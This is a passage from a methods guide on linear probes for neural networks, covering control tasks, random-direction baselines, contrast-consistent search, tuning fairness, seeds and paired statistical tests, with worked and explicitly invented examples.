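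The effect can also go the other way. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the linear probe's control accuracy was higher on an untrained LSTM (75.7%) than on ELMo's first layer (71.2%). Their untrained network kept ELMo's trained word embeddings. Li, Cotterell and Sachan instead reset all of GPT-2's weights and applied logistic regression to the last layer, which probably made the words harder to recognise. A difference in selectivity between two networks may therefore reflect how easily a probe can recognise the words in each, so the control accuracies should appear next to it.

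Li, Cotterell and Sachan also give an example where choosing a method by selectivity gives the wrong answer. They train a short series of vectors that goes in front of the text and makes GPT-2 output the tag itself, without a probe. This had the lowest selectivity of their three methods, 19.8 compared with 40.8 for logistic regression. Yet when tested on the random GPT-2, it was also the least able of the three to learn the task by itself. It scored 13.1% on the real tags, barely above the 12.6% for always guessing the majority class, while logistic regression scored 38.8%.

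*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) uses a control task for part-of-speech tagging in six languages. Selectivity was positive at every layer of all seven models, except in Igbo. The paper uses random networks instead for its other two tasks, because a control task needs a unit that recurs with a fixed label. A news topic applies to a whole article rather than a single word, and a person's name can span several words.

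### Untrained probe weights

A random probe direction is a set of weights w drawn at random and never trained. The probe predicts one class if w·h is positive and the other if it is negative. The opposite weights −w are equally likely to be drawn, and they correctly classify exactly the examples that w gets wrong. Random directions therefore average 50% accuracy on any two-class problem, even if the classes are perfectly separable.

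How far the accuracy of a random probe falls from 50% depends on the activations. Suppose the two class means lie three standard deviations on either side of zero along one direction, and the noise is equal in all d dimensions. A probe along the best direction gets 99.9%. A random direction typically overlaps with the best one by about 1/√d, so its accuracy is roughly Φ(3/√d), or 1 − Φ(3/√d) if it points the wrong way, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 1,000 this is 54% or 46%, and with d = 10 it is 83% or 17%. Activations often vary mainly along a few directions. If the classes differ along one of these, many random probes will separate them well, though half will have the labels backwards.

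The average stays at 50% only if the researcher leaves the backwards probes unchanged. Swapping the two labels whenever accuracy falls below 50% turns 17% into 83%. With d = 10, this raises the average over random directions from 50% to about 75%. The average stays below 83% because many directions overlap less than 1/√10 with the best one. Swapping the labels would also raise the wording classifier's score on negated statements from 0.35 to 0.65.

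Choosing among many directions inflates the score even when the activations contain nothing at all. These are the average scores of classifiers that flip a coin for each example, on balanced test sets:

| Test examples | One classifier | After swapping labels if below 50% | Best of 1,000 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 54% | 66% |
| 400 | 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 51% | 55% |

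A researcher who tries 1,000 independent directions on 100 examples and reports the best will get about 66% accuracy even if every direction only guesses at random. The same happens, less visibly, when someone tries many layers, prompts and token positions. The researcher can avoid this by making every choice on validation examples, including which side of the probe means "true", and then measuring accuracy once on separate test examples. The expected accuracy of random guessing is then 50% again.

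### Contrast-consistent search

The freedom to swap labels matters for contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way of looking for a "truth" direction in a language model without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They write each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and save the activations x⁺ and x⁻. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the x⁺ and the average "No" activation from all the x⁻, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability p by minimising

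[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input.

This loss isn't convex, whereas an ordinary linear probe's loss is. If weights θ with no bias give confident and consistent answers, then −θ does too, and both have a loss near zero. Halfway between θ and −θ, the weights are all zero, so every probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The starting weights can therefore determine where training ends, even when data are plentiful. Burns and colleagues train each probe 10 times and keep the run with the lowest loss, which they can compute without labels.

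θ and −θ give opposite answers, and the loss doesn't determine which one means "true". Burns and colleagues score both versions on the test set and report the better result. They describe this as a simplification and outline a way to choose without labels. CCS averaged 71.2% over 10 datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels.

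Their test sets mostly had 400 balanced examples, so swapping the labels would lift a coin-flip classifier only to 52%. Untrained random probes did much better in an informal replication with two of the models, averaging about 75% on some of the easier datasets under the same scoring rule. Noise can't explain this figure, so the correct answer must be one of the more prominent differences between the activations, as in the example with d = 10. CCS still beat the random probes, but by much less than it beat 50%. The replication used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90%, so its 75% isn't the right baseline for the 71.2% average over all 10 datasets.

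Most of the accuracy of CCS seems to come from the pairs themselves. Once the researcher has removed the average effect of "Yes" and "No", the main systematic difference between x⁺ and x⁻ is that one is correct. A much simpler method takes the difference between the two activations for each question and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, note that this method gets about 97% to 98% of the accuracy of CCS in the original experiments.

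They also tested whether CCS detects truth or some other feature of the text. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt, and trained CCS on activations from the language model Chinchilla-70B with 50 random starts. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. Although the probes differed only in their starting weights, a substantial number predicted the added word with 100% accuracy and others did not. In another test, the prompt described a character called Alice who always answers wrongly when a text is about a company. On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer rather than the correct one.

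Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss permits this. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if not. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can compute the feature, but the experiment shows that it can for "Banana" and "Shed".

Farquhar and colleagues include untrained probes as a baseline. A probe that perfectly predicts whether the word added to a prompt is "Banana" would easily beat that baseline if scored on that word. Comparing a trained probe with random ones can show that it learned something, but identifying what it learned requires other tests.

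*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* finds that CCS can also fail when the training labels are imbalanced, and notes that Burns and colleagues used only balanced training sets. One likely reason is that an unbalanced property varies less. If the answer is "yes" to a share q of the questions, the variance along a truth direction is proportional to q(1 − q), which falls by 64% when q goes from 0.5 to 0.9. Another property may then be more prominent. Balancing the training set requires knowing the answers, so a method that depends on balance isn't entirely unsupervised. Imbalance in the *test* set would also raise chance-level accuracy, because a probe that always outputs "no" gets 10% when nine in ten answers are "yes", and 90% once its outputs are swapped.

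*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses random directions to check probes that separate test prompts from ordinary user conversations. For every layer of six models, it draws 10 random directions and measures their AUC on 100 prompts of each kind. The averages are close to 0.5, while the trained probes score 0.7 or more. The paper concludes that the separation comes from the trained direction.

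The average of 0.5 is weak evidence for this, because the AUCs of w and −w add up to one. Random directions would average 0.5 even if nearly all of them separated the prompts well, half of them in reverse. The narrow bands reported around the average are better evidence. If the scores were unrelated to the labels, the AUCs of single directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.04 on a test set of this size. The comparison would be clearer if researchers reported how many random directions reach 0.7 or fall below 0.3, since a probe that can flip its sign can use either.

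## Choosing baselines and reporting the result

Which baseline a probe needs depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | Baseline | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training created this information | Untrained network | The probe scores higher on the trained network than on the same layer with random weights |
| The network adds to its input | Raw input | The probe scores higher on the layer than on pixels or token embeddings |
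| The network's own head can read it here | Fixed-softmax probe | The unchanged head beats the majority class at this layer |
| The coordinates change between layers | Identity map | A learned map between the layers beats passing the activation on unchanged |
| The probe did not memorise it | Control task | The probe scores much lower when each word has a random label |

In the first row, "created" means "made easier for a linear classifier to read". If researchers claim that the trained layers compute the property, they need both the untrained network and the raw input as baselines, because a probe on a trained layer can beat the untrained network without beating the raw input. If they claim only that a linear classifier can decode the property, the probe just has to beat the majority-class baseline.

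### Giving the baseline the same chance

If the baseline probe fits badly, the network looks better than it is. The baseline and network probes therefore need the same examples, penalty, tuning effort and stopping rule.

Unequal numbers of examples can distort a comparison between probes even when both seem to have plenty. In one of the simulations in *Excess Separability*, the baseline probes had half as many examples as the probes they were compared with, and the test found contamination in 21.7% of clean datasets. With equal numbers the rate was 6.7%, close to the intended 5%. A second simulation showed no such effect, so it depends on the data, but matching the numbers takes little effort if the researcher plans for it.

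Doubling every activation has the same effect on a ridge probe as dividing its penalty by four, so the same penalty can constrain a probe strongly on one set of features and weakly on another. The researcher should first rescale each feature to a common size, using only the training examples to find the scale, and then choose each probe's penalty by the same search. *Excess Separability* does this with a further split inside the training data, and gives the baseline the same splits and seeds as the main probe.

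Equal tuning effort requires more than trying the same number of settings. In *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder*, Kabra, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2026) retrained the last four of the 12 blocks of the image encoder DINOv2 so that a photograph and a depth map of the same scene would get similar features. They tried five learning rates for each linear probe on ImageNet and reported the best result. Probe accuracy on the class token rose from 80.1% with the original encoder to 83.5% with the retrained one, and they suggest that the alignment made the features more discriminative.

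But Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, got 83.7% from a linear probe on the class token of DINOv2 at the same size. They searched 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The two groups may have prepared the images differently or used slightly different versions of the encoder, but their probes on the original encoder differ by 3.6 points, more than the 3.4 points that the retraining appeared to add.

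Kabra and colleagues also classified ImageNet by nearest neighbours, which involves no trained probe, and got 81.94% before the retraining and 81.97% after it. On the original encoder, their linear probe did worse than the nearest-neighbour classifier, which may mean the probe fitted badly. The five learning rates could have suited the new features better. Rerunning both probes over a wider range would show how much of the gain remains. Researchers should routinely extend the search for both probes if the best setting for either lies at the edge.

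All probes being compared should stop training by the same criterion, such as a gradient tolerance or the lowest validation error, rather than after a fixed number of epochs.

Repeating the whole analysis with a new random label for every example, as *Excess Separability* does, can catch mistakes in any of its steps. If the probe then does consistently better than chance on held-out examples, information has leaked from them into training, usually through the rescaling or the data split.

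### Testing whether the start matters

The theory gives conditions under which the starting weights can change a probe's result, but a researcher can also test for this directly:

1. Fix the examples, features, optimiser and penalty, including the point that the penalty pulls towards.
2. Fit the probe from zero, from several random draws at a small and a large scale, and from the pretrained weights. If the probe trains a map in front of a frozen head, use the identity in place of the pretrained weights.
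3. Train every fit until the length of the gradient falls below a stated tolerance.
4. Compare the accuracies, and count the test examples on which the predictions differ.
5. Repeat this with the smallest training set that the study uses.

With a penalty, the tolerance limits how much the start can still matter. Suppose the researcher adds (c/2)·‖W‖² to a convex loss, and two fits W₁ and W₂ both stop with a gradient no longer than ε. Then

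‖W₁ − W₂‖ ≤ 2ε/c,

and their logits for an activation of length R differ by at most 2εR/c. An activation with 2,048 features, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, has a typical length of about 45. For c = 0.01 and ε = 0.000001, the logits can differ by at most 0.009, which will rarely change a prediction. A tolerance of 0.001 would allow a difference of 9. The actual difference may be far smaller than the limit, but the researcher would have to measure it.

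Without a penalty, a small gradient gives no such guarantee. In the earlier two-weight example, the probe that starts at b = −5 classifies its test point correctly only once w₁ exceeds 10. Its gradient has length 1/(1 + exp(w₁)), so a tolerance of 0.0001 stops training at w₁ ≈ 9.2, when the probe still misclassifies the test point. The limit also fails for maps like the tuned lens, whose normalisation layer makes the loss non-convex. In both cases, the researcher has to compare the fits instead.

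Comparing only the accuracies of probes trained from different starting points can miss a large effect. Two probes with 90% accuracy on the same 1,000 two-class examples make 100 errors each. If they make the same errors, they agree on every example, but if their errors don't overlap, they disagree on 200. In that case, the accuracy would still describe each probe fairly, but the researcher couldn't say which examples the layer encodes well, or treat the probe's weights as *the* direction of the property. If the accuracies differ too, the starting point is part of the method, and the researcher has to report it with the result or add a penalty that removes its influence.

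A study that makes claims about a new kind of data should include that data in its test set. If the test set closely resembles the training data, it may not show the effect of weights that training never changed.

### Seeds for the probe and for the network

A probe's seed sets its random starting weights and the order of its training examples. A network's seed does the same for the network, and changing it produces different activations to probe. Retraining the probe many times on one network measures only the variation due to the probe's seed.

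Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, separated variation between encoders from variation between probes when they compared two losses for training image encoders. For most combinations of dataset, architecture and loss, they trained four encoders from different seeds and fitted five linear probes to each. They averaged the five probe scores for each encoder and calculated a 95% interval from the four averages. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the standard loss scored 82.13 ± 0.92 and their modified loss scored 83.74 ± 0.18.

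Treating the 20 probes as 20 independent results would have made the intervals much too narrow. If all the variation came from the encoders, the ±0.92 would have shrunk to about ±0.24, even though the experiment had only four encoders. Fitting more probes wouldn't help, because they would only measure the same four encoders more precisely.

A study that makes a claim about a training method, as Erol and colleagues do, needs several trained networks, but one is enough for a claim about a single released model.

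Klubička and Kelleher retrained each of their probes, small nonlinear networks, 50 times and reported 99% intervals. For sentence length in GloVe vectors, the interval around the average AUC was only ±0.0005. That is the uncertainty in the average over retrainings, all scored on the same test sentences. Retraining 200 times would roughly halve the interval but give no more evidence about how the probes would perform on new sentences.

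They counted two scores as significantly different only if their intervals didn't overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference directly. When they probed BERT for verb tense, the original vectors scored 0.9135 ± 0.0008 and vectors with randomised lengths scored 0.9118 ± 0.0012. These intervals overlap slightly, so the difference isn't significant under their rule, but a direct test using the spreads implied by the intervals gives a p-value below 0.01. The difference of 0.0017 is probably too small to matter anyway, and a researcher should judge its size separately from its significance.

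### Test examples and paired comparisons

For an accuracy p on n independent test examples, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n).

A probe accuracy of 90% on 1,000 examples has a 95% confidence interval of ±1.9 points. The interval is wider if the examples aren't independent, as when many come from the same patient or contain the same word.

Two probes tested on the same examples usually find the same ones hard, so comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Suppose one probe gets 90% of 1,000 examples right and another gets 88%. If we treat the scores as independent, the difference is 2 ± 2.7 points, which is inconclusive. A paired test instead looks only at the examples that exactly one of the probes gets right:

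| Only the 90% probe is right | Only the 88% probe is right | Difference with 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2 ± 1.2 points | 0.002 |
| 110 | 90 | 2 ± 2.8 points | 0.18 |

The accuracies are the same in both rows. The p-values come from McNemar's test and give the probability that a fair coin would split the disagreements at least this unevenly. Researchers can publish each probe's prediction for every test example so that readers can run a paired test.

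A paired test of two fitted probes still leaves out the variation from fitting them. In simulations, *Excess Separability* reported a nonexistent effect in 3.0% to 8.7% of cases, depending on the setting, when it resampled the test items but kept the fitted probe. The rate was between 2.0% and 2.5% when it shuffled the labels and refitted the probe each time. Refitting takes little compute for ridge regression because the predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. The researcher calculates the matrix once, and each new set of labels needs only one multiplication.

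### Reporting the best of a sweep

Lowe and colleagues trained their ImageNet probes with 25 settings each and reported the highest accuracy on the same validation images they used to choose the setting. They then took the better of two probes, one on the class token and one on the average of the image patches. I-JEPA, one of the methods they compared against, has no class token, so its score is the best of 25 results, while most of the others are the best of 50.

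The highest score among many settings tends to overstate true accuracy, as it does with the best of many random directions. If 25 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would exceed their true accuracy by about 1.97 standard errors on average, or 1.9 percentage points on 1,000 test examples at 90% accuracy. In practice the bias is smaller, because probes trained on the same features make many of the same errors. If their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the bias falls to about 0.6 points.

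ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so at 75% accuracy the bias from choosing settings on the same images used to report the result would be at most about 0.4 points. With the smallest encoder, Lowe and colleagues' method scored 70.4% against I-JEPA's 52.4%, and the way they chose the settings can't explain an 18-point lead. Kabra and colleagues compared results using the best of five learning rates, which would add a bias of about 0.2 points even if they chose the rate on the images they report. An unsuitable range of learning rates is a much bigger concern in their comparison.

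Choosing settings by their test accuracy could by itself produce an apparent improvement when the test set is small. Lowe and colleagues avoided this on VTAB, a collection of 19 image tasks with 1,000 training images each. They trained on 800 images, used the other 200 to choose among 121 settings, retrained on all 1,000 with the chosen setting, and only then measured accuracy on the test set. Erol and colleagues also held back 20% of the labelled training images for choosing settings.

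### An invented example with every reading for one layer

The numbers in this example are invented. A 12-layer network labels each word in a sentence with one of 10 parts of speech, and a researcher probes layer 6. All the scores come from the same 1,000 test words, and all the probes use the same training words and penalty search.

| Reading | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predicting the most common tag | 20% |
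| Probe on the token embeddings | 82% |
| Probe on layer 6 of untrained networks, average of 20 | 85% |
| Probe on layer 6, started at zero | 93% |
| Probe on layer 6, started at random weights | 93% |
| Probe on layer 6, with one random tag per word | 70% |
| The network's own head on layer 6 | 41% |
| Learned linear map from layer 6 to layer 12, then the head | 88% |

Each comparison supports a different statement about the layer:

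| Comparison | Difference | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and most common tag | 73 points | A linear classifier can decode the tag from layer 6 |
| Probe and token embeddings | 11 points | The layers up to 6 make the tag easier to read |
| Probe and untrained networks | 8 points | Training, and not only the architecture, makes it easier to read |
| Real tags and random tags | 23 points | The probe learns real tags better than arbitrary ones |
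| Head and most common tag | 21 points | The network's head can already read some tags here |
| Probe and head | 52 points | Many of the tags are decodable but not aligned with the head |
| Learned map and identity map | 47 points | The coordinates change between layers 6 and 12 |
| Zero start and random start | 0 points, with 2 words labelled differently | The start hardly matters for this probe |

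The identity map followed by the head is the same as the fixed-softmax probe, so it also scores 41%. As with the regressions of Yom Din and colleagues, the learned map's 47-point gain may not come entirely from a change of coordinates.

The evidence against memorising is the weakest in the table, because the probe also got 70% on random tags. Testing the probe on words that never appeared in training would be more informative. The untrained networks' 3-point lead over the token embeddings is also uncertain. Even for a single untrained network, the difference has a margin of about ±3.3 points if we treat the two scores as independent, so the researcher would need a paired test before claiming that random layers help.

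The main result could read: "A linear probe on layer 6 scored 93% on 1,000 words (95% interval 91.4 to 94.6), compared with 82% on token embeddings and an average of 85% on 20 untrained networks. All probes started at zero and were trained until the gradient norm fell below 0.000001. They used an L2 penalty towards zero, with its strength chosen on separate validation words."

### Raw gain and scaled gain

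Scaled gain is the share of the baseline's errors that a probe removes, the measure used earlier to compare trained and untrained LSTMs:

scaled gain = (accuracy − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

For the trained and untrained networks in the invented example, it is 0.08/0.15, or 53%.

If two layers have the same baseline, raw and scaled gain always rank them in the same order, because both subtract the same number and scaling divides by the same number. This is the case for the majority class and for the raw input. An untrained network or a control task gives each layer its own baseline, and the two measures can then disagree. Suppose a researcher compares two layers of another network with their untrained counterparts:

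| Layer | Untrained baseline | Trained accuracy | Raw gain | Scaled gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 60% |
| B | 80% | 95% | 15 points | 75% |

Layer A has twice the raw gain of layer B, but layer B has the higher scaled gain. On 1,000 test examples, training lets the probe classify 300 more correctly at layer A, which removes 60% of its 500 errors, and 150 more at layer B, which removes 75% of its 200 errors. Raw gain is the better measure of how many more examples the probe gets right, and scaled gain is the better measure of how much of the gap to perfect accuracy training closes.

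One extra point of accuracy raises the scaled gain by 2 points at layer A and by 5 at layer B. With 1,000 independent examples for each score, the 95% margins are about ±5.5 points for A and ±7.4 for B, so B's lead here is larger than the noise, but it wouldn't be with 100 examples.

Wrong labels also affect the comparison. If 4% of the test labels are wrong in a way that no probe could predict, the best achievable accuracy is 96%. Replacing the 1 in the formula with 0.96 raises layer B's scaled gain from 75% to 94% and layer A's from 60% to 65%. The researcher should therefore report the accuracy and baseline for each layer, so that readers can calculate either measure and assume a different maximum accuracy.
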